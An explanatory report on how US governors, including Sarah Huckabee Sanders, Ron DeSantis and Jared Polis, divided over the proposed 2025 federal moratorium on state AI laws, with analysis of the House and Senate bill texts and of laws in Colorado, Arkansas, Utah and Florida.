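# Governors' divided positions on a federal moratorium over state AI laws

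## What would the moratorium have done to state AI laws already passed?

In 2025 the United States Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws. The House approved the ban in May as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Governors had split over the ban, but not along party lines. Seventeen Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas signed a letter against it. Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, and Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, also opposed it. Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat who had signed one of the broadest state AI laws, supported a federal pause.

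The governors argued about whether states may regulate AI at all, whether the laws they had already enacted should survive, and what Congress must offer in exchange for overriding them. The answers depend on what each bill would have done, and some summaries from the time differ from the bill text on these points.

### Preemption and the missing federal rules

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that under this clause, federal law can supersede state law when the two conflict. Congress usually displaces state rules because it has written its own, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI preemption this way, as Congress overriding state laws with national standards. National standards are federal AI rules that apply in every state. They can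 set a floor, which lets states require more, as the federal minimum wage does, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

The moratorium would have preempted state AI laws, stopping states from enforcing them for a fixed number of years, without putting federal rules in their place. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the provision "barren of substitute oversight" and argues that it strained the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The federal AI programme in the same section of the bill would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its own computer systems, but placed no duty on any AI company. Supporters of a pause saw the problem as the "patchwork", the critics' word for AI rules that differ from state to state, and a pause would address that even if Congress wrote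 no new rules.

### The House text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, which reports the 215–214 vote of 22 May, describes a ban on "enacting and enforcing" AI rules, but the bill's text covered only enforcement. States could still have passed AI laws but not enforced them.

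The House moratorium applied to "any law", including those already passed, so existing laws would have stayed in the state codes but been unenforceable until 2035. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the ban would have preempted existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, along with more than 1,000 pending bills.

The definitions widened the moratorium's reach. An "AI system" was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that operated "in whole or in part" using AI. An "automated decision system" could be any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics, even one without AI in the usual sense, if it issued a score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced a human decision. Under that wording, the moratorium would have covered a conventional credit-scoring formula and a state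 rule about how lenders may use one.

The exceptions were narrower than they sound in summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, listed them as pro-innovation measures, federal and generally applicable laws, and provisions establishing criminal liability. A generally applicable law is one, such as a law against fraud, that covers AI only because it covers everyone. In the bill, however, the House joined the non-criminal conditions with "and", so that a law had to satisfy all of them:

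- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to ease the adoption of AI, by removing legal obstacles or streamlining permits and similar procedures.
- It could place no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same manner on comparable systems without AI.
- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

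Under a literal reading, an ordinary fraud statute fails the first condition because no legislature passed it to promote AI. A state could answer that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI and therefore needs no exception. The drafters probably meant this, but a court would have had to decide it.

Even a more clearly worded exception for generally applicable laws would have left room for dispute. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock 2025) finds very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means in this context. California's law on transparency for the most advanced models singles out AI companies, so it would almost certainly fall outside the exception. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify because it forbids copying an artist's voice without authorisation using any technology, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI.

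The exception for criminal penalties applied independently, protecting any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty. A disclosure duty would have been unenforceable during the moratorium if backed by a civil fine, but enforceable if backed by a misdemeanour charge. The House added this exception and the reference to interstate commerce shortly before the vote. Hung and the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* quote the older wording, which has neither.

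### The Senate's broadband condition

The One Big Beautiful Bill was a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars such bills from including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy purpose. A bare ban on state enforcement was unlikely to meet that test, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, pointed out. The Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore proposed text on 5 June that would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. That text also dropped the exception for criminal penalties. On 25 June the committee renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD). The Senate parliamentarian allowed that version.

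According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, the $500 million was optional and a participating state's "tech-neutral" laws were safe. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the conditions reached all of BEAD's existing $42.45 billion, though the new money was only about 1.2 percent of that amount. The bill blocked new obligations under "this section", meaning the whole BEAD statute. States had received their allocations, but none had yet committed money to the companies that would build the networks. The federal agency in charge could also take back existing grants and reissue them with the AI conditions attached. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), reviewing the bill as it stood on 30 June, thought a court would most likely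 agree that all $42.45 billion was at stake, though it was not certain.

By then Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on recording artists and on child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, the compromise text posted by Blackburn's office, applied the five-year pause only to states that accepted some of the new $500 million. Accepting it could also put a state's other grants at risk, because the agency could take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that broke the pause, and the text did not limit those words to the new money.

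The compromise also replaced the "and" in the House's exemption, so a law could qualify either by promoting AI or by being generally applicable, provided its fees were fair. It named Blackburn's concerns as examples of generally applicable law, along with child online safety and unfair or deceptive practices. But such a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the laws Blackburn meant to save would probably fail this test. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is almost inevitably disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock also expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to stop it, which would have left the meaning of "disproportionate" to years of litigation.

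Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reported that Blackburn withdrew from the deal during the Senate's voting session and joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike his own language, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Senators struck their own funding condition and never voted separately on the outright ban in the House's section 43201(c), though Hung treats the vote as a rejection of that section. Trump signed the bill on 4 July without either provision.

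### Later attempts

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes. House Republican leaders were then considering using the annual defense bill to override state laws, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Trump's allies did not always seek a federal standard. S&P Global (2025) listed Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce as supporters of another moratorium. It also cited an industry association's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, much of it tax revenue from a productivity boom that the association expected AI to bring. Like the summer proposal, a renewed moratorium would have applied to state laws already passed without setting federal rules to replace them. Congress passed the defense bill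 without a moratorium.

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot suspend a state statute, because the Supremacy Clause gives that power to federal law, not to a president's instructions to his staff. It can still put pressure on states. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to sue over state AI laws it considers unconstitutional or already preempted, though a court would have to agree before any law was struck down. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that no other agency met the order's deadline of 11 March. The order also told the Commerce Department to restrict broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025) reported. Telecompetitor's *Trump administration to states* specifies that the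 restriction applied to non-deployment funds, the part of the programme not spent on building networks. States can keep their laws if they give up this money. The order therefore targets enacted laws without overriding them, and it sets no rules for AI companies.

It did ask White House advisers to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's policy, a description broad enough to include laws already passed. The White House framework of March 2026 was such a proposal. It did not change state law or give companies binding federal rules, since only Congress could enact it.

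The fullest attempt at preemption came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could displace three already enacted state laws on developers of the most advanced models. Unlike the moratorium, it would replace the state laws with federal rules. Those rules rely on private audits of trained models, and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that no federal agency could veto a release.

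A Senate draft followed in September 2026, but it had no more legal force than the House draft. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were by then before the two chambers. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development but saw no quick path to a law. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a moratorium nor a national standard, although the National Governors Association had set out principles for such a standard.

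### Utah's disclosure law under three texts

Utah, a Republican state, requires businesses to disclose when a consumer is interacting with generative AI. According to Cantwell, the state also imposes liability when an AI system that was not properly disclosed violates consumer protection law.

Under the House text, Utah could not have enforced its disclosure duty, because the duty regulates AI systems, is meant to inform consumers rather than speed adoption, and applies only to AI. The criminal exception would have helped only if breaking the duty were a crime. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought the fix was easy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* quotes his proposal that states require the same disclosure from all similar systems, AI or not. Utah's legislature would have had to rewrite the law to do this,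 and the new version would have met the House's second condition but not its first. The state would therefore still have had to persuade a court that a neutral rule does not regulate AI.

Under the Senate's five-year text, Utah could have kept enforcing its law by declining money from the new fund. If it had accepted the money, the law's disclosure requirement would probably have been suspended for five years, because a rule written for generative AI is hard to present as generally applicable. Utah's ordinary law against deceptive practices would have been much more likely to survive. Under the earlier ten-year text, as Cantwell read it, declining the new money would not have been enough, because Utah would also have had to suspend enforcement to keep the $317 million in broadband funds already allocated to it.

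The Obernolte–Trahan draft would leave Utah's disclosure duty in place. The draft would override laws on how companies develop models, but Utah's law governs what a business tells its customers once a model is in use. DLA Piper lists laws on commercial chatbot interactions among those the draft would not affect.

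## Why did seventeen Republican governors and Ron DeSantis oppose the moratorium?

The governors who signed Sanders's letter mainly wanted to keep AI laws their states had already passed, while DeSantis, who did not sign it, mainly wanted Florida to stay free to pass new ones. Both complained that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws it meant to block.

### The letter of 27 June 2025

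Four days before the Senate vote, Sanders and sixteen other Republican governors wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The Republican governors (2025) began by praising the One Big Beautiful Bill for cutting taxes, moving people off welfare and helping to secure the border. They then asked the leaders to remove "one small portion", the moratorium, before the bill reached Trump's desk. They described the moratorium as something Congress had added, which allowed them to oppose it while declaring support for the president.

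Their main objection was that the provision "threatens to undo all the work states have done" against the misuse of AI. They cited Utah's disclosure law and three Arkansas laws, which cover copyright in AI output, the use of a person's likeness and sexually explicit images. They wrote that the moratorium would keep such protections from taking effect for ten years while the country waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress.

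The governors called the state measures changes that "every state, and Congress, should get behind", so a federal law with similar protections would have met this objection. They did not say whether that law should let states set stricter rules.

The governors also objected that Congress was taking away the right of any state to regulate AI "in any way", and doing so in a budget bill "without a thoughtful public debate". They called this the antithesis of what the Founders had envisioned. This was a political argument about federalism, and the governors did not claim that Congress lacked the constitutional power to preempt state laws. "In any way" was too strong, since both the House and Senate versions spared some state laws.

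The governors agreed with their opponents that AI is the next front in industrial competition with China. They replied that states had already acted against China by banning companies affiliated with it from owning farmland and property near military bases, and that the country should not sacrifice its people's health and safety to win. The land bans show that the signatories took the rivalry seriously, but they have no bearing on the disputed question of whether state AI laws slow American developers. On that question, the governors simply asserted that states had curbed the worst abuses while encouraging growth.

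Sanders had made much the same case earlier that week in a Washington Post article, *America Can’t Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*. She also doubted that Congress would ever write the missing rules, because it had moved at a "glacial" pace to protect children from social media and she expected industry lobbying to paralyse it again. She said Illinois, which has a Democratic governor, had guidelines similar to those of Arkansas. She also claimed that the moratorium would, for ten years, stop Arkansas and other states from outlawing AI-made child pornography.

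Both the letter and the article describe the House's outright ban, although the Senate had by then replaced it with the broadband condition. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* reported that the parliamentarian approved that condition on the day of the letter, as long as it applied only to the new $500 million.

### Who signed and who did not

The Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress* speaks of Sanders leading "a group of 17", and its list of names shows that the seventeen include her. The others were:

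- Kay Ivey of Alabama, Mike Dunleavy of Alaska, Brian Kemp of Georgia and Brad Little of Idaho
- Kim Reynolds of Iowa, Jeff Landry of Louisiana, Mike Kehoe of Missouri and Greg Gianforte of Montana
- Jim Pillen of Nebraska, Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma and Henry McMaster of South Carolina
- Larry Rhoden of South Dakota, Bill Lee of Tennessee, Spencer Cox of Utah and Mark Gordon of Wyoming

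Ten Republican governors did not sign: those of Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Hampshire, Ohio, Texas, Vermont, Virginia and West Virginia. This does not mean that they supported the moratorium. DeSantis is the clearest example, since he had publicly attacked it seventeen days earlier. There is also reason to doubt that Texas supported it. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) lists Texas with Colorado, Maine and Utah among states that recently required disclosures to consumers who interact with AI, a kind of law the House text would have made unenforceable.

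### The three Arkansas laws under the bill's exceptions

Sanders's office identified the Arkansas laws in the letter as Acts 977, 159 and 927 of 2025. The moratorium would have treated them very differently.

Act 977 (Arkansas General Assembly, *HB1877*, 2025) extended the state's 1979 law on child exploitation to AI-made images that an ordinary viewer would take to show an actual child. Because these are criminal offences, the House's exception for criminal penalties would have let Arkansas keep prosecuting them. Sanders's claim about child pornography was therefore wrong about the House text. The claim was stronger against the Senate committee's text of 5 June, which dropped the criminal exception, but only if Arkansas wanted the broadband money. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, Arkansas passed several laws on sexual deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of a person)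 in 2025. Any that relied on civil suits alone would not have qualified for the House's criminal exception.

Act 159 amended Arkansas's Publicity Rights Protection Act to cover a person's likeness, photograph or voice when someone reproduces it with AI and uses it commercially. Arkansas could have argued that the amendment regulates the commercial use of people's identities and concerns AI only incidentally. If a court had disagreed, the amendment would not have qualified for the House's exemption, because legislators did not pass it to speed the adoption of AI. The older publicity law would have been more likely to survive, so people in Arkansas might have lost the explicit protection against AI copies but kept the general protection.

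The letter calls Act 927 "basic copyright guidelines". Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes it more exactly as an ownership right separate from those in federal intellectual property law. Under the act, the person who supplies the prompt owns a generative AI tool's output, and the person who supplies the training data owns the trained model. Employers own what their employees make with AI on the job, and nobody gains ownership of output that infringes an existing copyright. Digital Policy Alert's *Act Regarding the Ownership of Model Training and Content* dates the act's entry into force to 5 August 2025, so it had been enacted but had not yet taken effect when the governors wrote.

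Act 927 was probably the safest of the non-criminal laws. It assigns ownership and does not tell developers how to build or run a system, so Arkansas could fairly argue that it does not regulate AI. The state could also have said that clear ownership encourages businesses to use AI, and the House exemption was meant for laws with that purpose. The ban also applied to enforcement by states and local governments, whereas ownership disputes usually arise between private parties. The drafters did not settle whether a state court "enforces" a law by applying it in such a dispute.

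Utah's disclosure duty, which the House text would have suspended, supported the governors' central claim better than any of the Arkansas laws did. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* predicted that courts would decide which state laws the moratorium blocked. That alone gave governors a reasonable ground for opposition, since states might have had to defend even permitted laws in court.

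### Did the letter change the Senate's vote?

In *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, Sanders called the 99–1 vote "a monumental win for state leaders" and thanked Marsha Blackburn for getting it through. Her office also gave Sanders some of the credit in the headline.

Some Republicans in Congress, however, had opposed the moratorium before the letter. Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025), published on 5 June, reported that several Republican senators had already come out against the ban, which critics called a "giveaway to Big Tech". According to PolitiFact, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote on 3 June that she would have voted against the whole bill if she had known the provision was in it. *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), a transcript from Senator Maria Cantwell's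 office, shows Cantwell and Blackburn campaigning together on 18 June with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. Sanders wrote that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had promised to force a vote on the Senate floor.

The letter put useful home-state pressure on Republicans in Congress, since Rhoden governs Thune's state, Landry governs Johnson's, and Lee governs Blackburn's. Their signatures probably made it harder for Republican senators to treat the complaint as a Democratic cause. But there is no direct evidence that the letter changed a vote, and it did not keep Blackburn from negotiating her short-lived compromise with Cruz. Senator Markey's office later placed the governors in a "massive, bipartisan coalition" with attorneys general, state lawmakers and advocates, which describes their role better than Sanders's headline does.

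### DeSantis's defence of laws not yet written

DeSantis's first documented statement against the moratorium dates from 10 June 2025, when he was in Jacksonville to sign Brooke's Law. The law is named after a woman whose photograph someone turned into a sexual deepfake when she was in high school. It requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a request, Orlando Weekly reported. According to Florida Politics, DeSantis spoke of protections he might want to pass later, "working with the Legislature if that's warranted", rather than defending Brooke's Law as Sanders defended her own state's law. He said AI was progressing so fast that anyone could soon appear in a video saying the opposite of what they believed, and that states had to keep their ability to respond.

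On 30 June, DeSantis vetoed a bill directing the state to study AI's effects on jobs, saying the report would probably be obsolete by the time it came out. The same reasoning counts against freezing state law for ten years. A week later, Orlando Weekly quoted him promising a "coherent approach" that would not hand control to "a bunch of tech overlords".

When Trump and House Republicans revived preemption in November, DeSantis called taking jurisdiction from the states "a subsidy to Big Tech", StateScoop reported. Sanders also opposed the new attempt, according to *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025). On 4 December DeSantis announced his own AI legislation. He opposed a moratorium because of what it "would prevent FL from enacting", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*.

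DeSantis relied more on legal arguments as Trump turned to an executive order. In posts on 8 December, quoted in WUSF's *President Donald Trump eyes AI regulation amid Florida attention*, he accepted that Congress could "theoretically" preempt the states by passing a law. But he objected that Congress had proposed no "coherent regulatory scheme" and wanted only to block the states for ten years, which he called "an AI amnesty". He also doubted that such an unpopular measure had the votes to pass.

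Trump signed the order three days later. At a public discussion on 15 December, DeSantis said that only Congress could preempt states, under its Article I powers, and that a president could not do it by order. The Capitolist's *Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s order, DeSantis says* also quotes his view that the order left room for child safety laws like the ones he wanted. The order did make an exception for child safety, but only in the federal legislation that White House advisers were to draft. It did not bar the Justice Department from suing. DeSantis told the same audience that Florida would win such a suit because it would be acting within its Tenth Amendment rights. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reports that he expected any such case to rest on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate trade even when Congress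 has passed nothing on the subject.

By June 2026 the White House was discussing with allies in Congress how to revive preemption. DeSantis responded that overriding the states without "a sensible federal framework" was "just an amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). That condition leaves open the possibility that he would accept preemption if federal rules came with it. Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft containing federal rules a week earlier, but he did not say in the post whether those rules would be enough.

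A compromise that exempted all existing state laws could have divided the seventeen governors from DeSantis. It would have addressed most of the examples in Sanders's letter but given DeSantis much less, because the legislation he cared about did not yet exist. Their positions did overlap, since the governors also defended the states' general right to regulate, and DeSantis's plan included re-enacting Florida's existing rules on deepfakes.

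### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) proposes a wide range of AI rules. Parents would be able to read their children's conversations with chatbots and limit the hours of use, and companies would have to alert parents to worrying behaviour. Businesses would have to tell customers when they were dealing with AI. The plan would bar AI from providing licensed therapy, insurers from denying claims based solely on an AI system's decision, and state and local agencies from using DeepSeek or other Chinese-made AI tools. A companion proposal would stop utilities from charging residents more to support data centres and would let local governments refuse data centres.

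Tom Leek, a Republican state senator, filed the AI part as Senate Bill 482. The version the Senate passed focused on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. According to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), minors would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account, and chatbot operators would have had to remind users at least once an hour that they were not talking to a human. The bill also restricted the sale of personal data, the commercial use of AI-made likenesses and the use of AI teaching tools before sixth grade. Companies would have had 45 days to correct most violations before facing fines of up to $50,000, according to Caputo's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026).

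The state Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on 4 March 2026. It died in the Florida House on 13 March without a vote, according to the bill's official history, the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026) quotes House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, as saying that "the federal government should take care of AI".

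DeSantis tried again in a special session he had called mainly to redraw the state's congressional districts. On 28 April the Senate passed the same measure 37 to 1. The only opponent, Republican Erin Grall, thought it was too weak. She argued that it would convince parents they were protected while giving them few rights they could use (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez refused to take it up, noting that no House member had filed a version. DeSantis accused the House of "political shenanigans" and of giving in to the technology industry, according to Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026).

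Mitchell (2026) reports in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* that White House officials contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill, and that they put similar pressure on child safety bills in Missouri, Tennessee and Utah. A source close to the House leadership told her that Perez already opposed the bill, so the lobbying may not have changed the outcome. The lobbying does weaken DeSantis's assurance in December that the administration did not object to laws of this kind. Perez had also been feuding with the governor over other issues, and the House rejected DeSantis's vaccine bill on the same day.

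The Florida House blocked the bill that DeSantis had cited as his reason for resisting a moratorium. This does not defeat his argument, because a state that is free to legislate is also free not to. But it means that a federal ban in the spring of 2026 would have affected Florida less in practice than he had suggested.

### The patchwork objection

In December 2025, Trump argued against a patchwork of state laws, writing that nobody could expect a company "to get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something". In Florida, Perez similarly objected to "50 different proposals" on AI.

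The seventeen governors never directly addressed the difficulty of complying with different laws in different states. They presented variation as a strength, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and learn from the results. A company that must follow all of those rules at once may see variation as a burden. The governors gave a better answer when they suggested that Congress adopt protections like their own, which could give companies a common set of rules without leaving people unprotected in the meantime. But the rules would be uniform only if states then stopped adding to them, which the governors did not offer to do.

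DeSantis answered the objection at the discussion on 15 December. He said members of Congress had told him they wanted to stop California from doing things that were "woke". He shared their dislike but said it was "not a reason to take away Florida's rights", and added that technology companies leaned that way without any help from California. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop all fifty states from legislating because of one. It is less convincing for a developer that sells the same model in California and Florida, which would still have to comply with the laws of both.

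## Why did Jared Polis support pausing state laws, including Colorado's?

Jared Polis gave more weight than the Republican governors did to the objection that companies would face a patchwork of state AI laws. He wanted a single national law, and he was willing to suspend Colorado's while Congress wrote one. He had doubts about the Colorado law from the day he signed it.

### SB 24-205 and the signing letter

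Senate Bill 24-205, which Polis signed on 17 May 2024, targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from the use of AI. It covered high-risk systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out separate duties for developers, who build the systems, and deployers, the businesses that use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination and had to report problems to the state attorney general within 90 days.

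Developers also had to give deployers the information needed to assess a system's impact. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. They had to tell people when AI would play a substantial part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

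The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states could copy, but Connecticut's governor then threatened a veto. Rodriguez went ahead alone, although Polis's administration had urged him to settle for a task force, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). This left Colorado with rules that no other state shared.

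Polis told lawmakers in a letter that he was signing Colorado's AI law "with reservations". He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state laws that could deter competition. He thought the federal government was better placed to protect consumers from AI discrimination, and he wanted it to "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". If Congress did not act, he wanted Colorado's legislature to amend the law. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until 1 February 2026, which he told reporters left "ample time for any improvements".

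### From a failed amendment to a federal pause

Colorado used little of that time well. On 28 April 2025, nine days before the legislative session ended, Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, which would have delayed the law to 2027, narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination and removed some reporting duties. According to the Reason Foundation (2025), a libertarian think tank, the bill would also have exempted small businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue.

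The bill failed on 5 May, when Rodriguez asked the committee to drop it. Hours later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet and other Democrats asked the legislature simply to delay the law until January 2027. The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025) reported that by then it was almost too late to introduce a new bill.

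While the moratorium was moving through the US House, Polis's office announced that he supported preempting state laws "for several years" so that Congress could work out a national solution. His office added that he would have preferred a pause shorter than the proposed ten years, according to Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025).

Polis argued that different state rules burden companies and leave consumers worse off, that Congress can write a better law for the whole country, and that a pause would give it time to do so.

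### What different state rules cost

The Reason Foundation supported Polis's case by citing a first-year compliance cost of about $20,000 per company, which it attributed to the economist Will Rinehart. Polis's office did not use the figure. The closest estimate in Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) is $21,874 to $32,810, for California's rules on automated decisions. Economists working for California calculated that range by multiplying the 240 to 360 hours they assumed programmers would need to comply by an hourly wage of $91.14. They expected later years to cost 15 to 30 percent as much, or roughly $3,300 to $9,800.

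The hours were an educated guess that the economists extrapolated from industry experts' answers about California's other new rules. Rinehart calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and suspects that they are too low, partly because small firms would have to hire contractors. At the market rate he cites, $395 an hour, the same work would cost $94,800 to $142,200. He also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates ranged from 80 to 730 hours.

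The figure measures the burden of one state's rules, so even if accurate, it would not show the cost of a patchwork of state laws. A national law with the same duties would cost companies about as much. Polis's argument depends on the extra cost of complying with a second and third state's rules, which could be small if each state accepts the same paperwork. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses in California, but that figure also covers one state and includes privacy and cybersecurity rules.

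Colorado's 2026 draft rules provide better evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objects that they define key terms more broadly than California or Connecticut does. The Chamber was lobbying for narrower rules, but the difference it describes could mean that Colorado regulates a hiring tool that California does not. A company would then have to analyse the same product twice.

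Polis's office did not explain why a patchwork would leave consumers worse off. One plausible reason is that people in states without AI laws get no protection, and a national law would help them. A pause would not help them, and it would take protection away from people in states that had passed AI laws. Consumer advocates told The Colorado Sun in 2024 that AI was already discriminating in background checks and the screening of job applications.

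### Would Congress have used the time?

Few of the moratorium's critics in Colorado denied that a good national law would be preferable, but they doubted that Congress would pass one. Congress considered more than 150 AI regulation bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed none, according to a Brennan Center count in Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). More than 120 others were pending by late September 2025.

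Lack of time was not the obvious obstacle to a national law. State laws do not prevent Congress from legislating, and the moratorium set no deadline for a national law. The moratorium might have delayed one, since companies that wanted relief from state rules would already have had it. Polis could have answered that a national compromise gets harder the longer Congress waits, because every new state law gives its supporters something to defend.

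Events have tested this premise only in part. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June 2026 without a moratorium, and Roll Call described it as joining "growing ranks" of AI frameworks in Congress. Lawmakers could evidently draft national rules while states kept theirs, but passing them was harder. In November, Londono (2026) looked to the next Congress for legislation and warned, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that it would have to survive a presidential veto. By then, a pause that began in July 2025 would have run for sixteen months without a national law.

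### Weiser's objection

Weiser, a Democrat who was running for governor, shared many of Polis's doubts about SB 24-205. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he called SB 24-205 "a problematic law" and recommended a one-year delay. He thought businesses using AI should perhaps only have to disclose that use, not carry out costly impact assessments.

On 16 May 2025, Colorado Attorney General Weiser helped lead forty attorneys general in opposing the moratorium. *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025) objects that the moratorium would remove state protections "without replacing them with a viable federal regulatory framework". It also predicts that AI would be "entirely unregulated at any level". That prediction was overstated, because existing federal law would still have applied. But no federal law imposed the duties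 in Colorado's SB 24-205, so the central objection was sound.

Weiser's support for delaying Colorado's law was consistent with his opposition to a federal moratorium. Colorado's legislature could end a delay once it had fixed the law, whereas only Congress could shorten a moratorium. A moratorium would also have suspended laws that nobody in Colorado wanted to change. In a letter to congressional leaders that November, Weiser accepted that a "robust and protective" federal law could preempt state rules if state attorneys general could enforce it. He and Polis wanted much the same outcome, but Weiser wanted the federal protections first, while Polis was willing to suspend state laws before Congress had written any.

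Brianna Titone, a Democratic state representative who co-sponsored SB 24-205, called the ten-year ban "crazy" and argued that states create models for each other and for Congress. Rodriguez later told Colorado Politics that states "can't just sit around and wait for the feds to do nothing".

### What a pause would have done to a law not yet in force

If Trump had signed the House moratorium on 4 July 2025, it would have begun almost seven months before SB 24-205 was due to take effect, so no Coloradan would have lost a right they could already use. But the attorney general could not have enforced the law until July 2035, more than nine years after its planned start. Even a three-year pause, which is closer to "several years", would have lasted until July 2028.

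A pause would therefore have given Polis the delay that his own legislature had just failed to pass, and a much longer one than he had requested. This probably added to its appeal, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because he had asked for federal preemption a year earlier, when he still expected the legislature to fix the law.

### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

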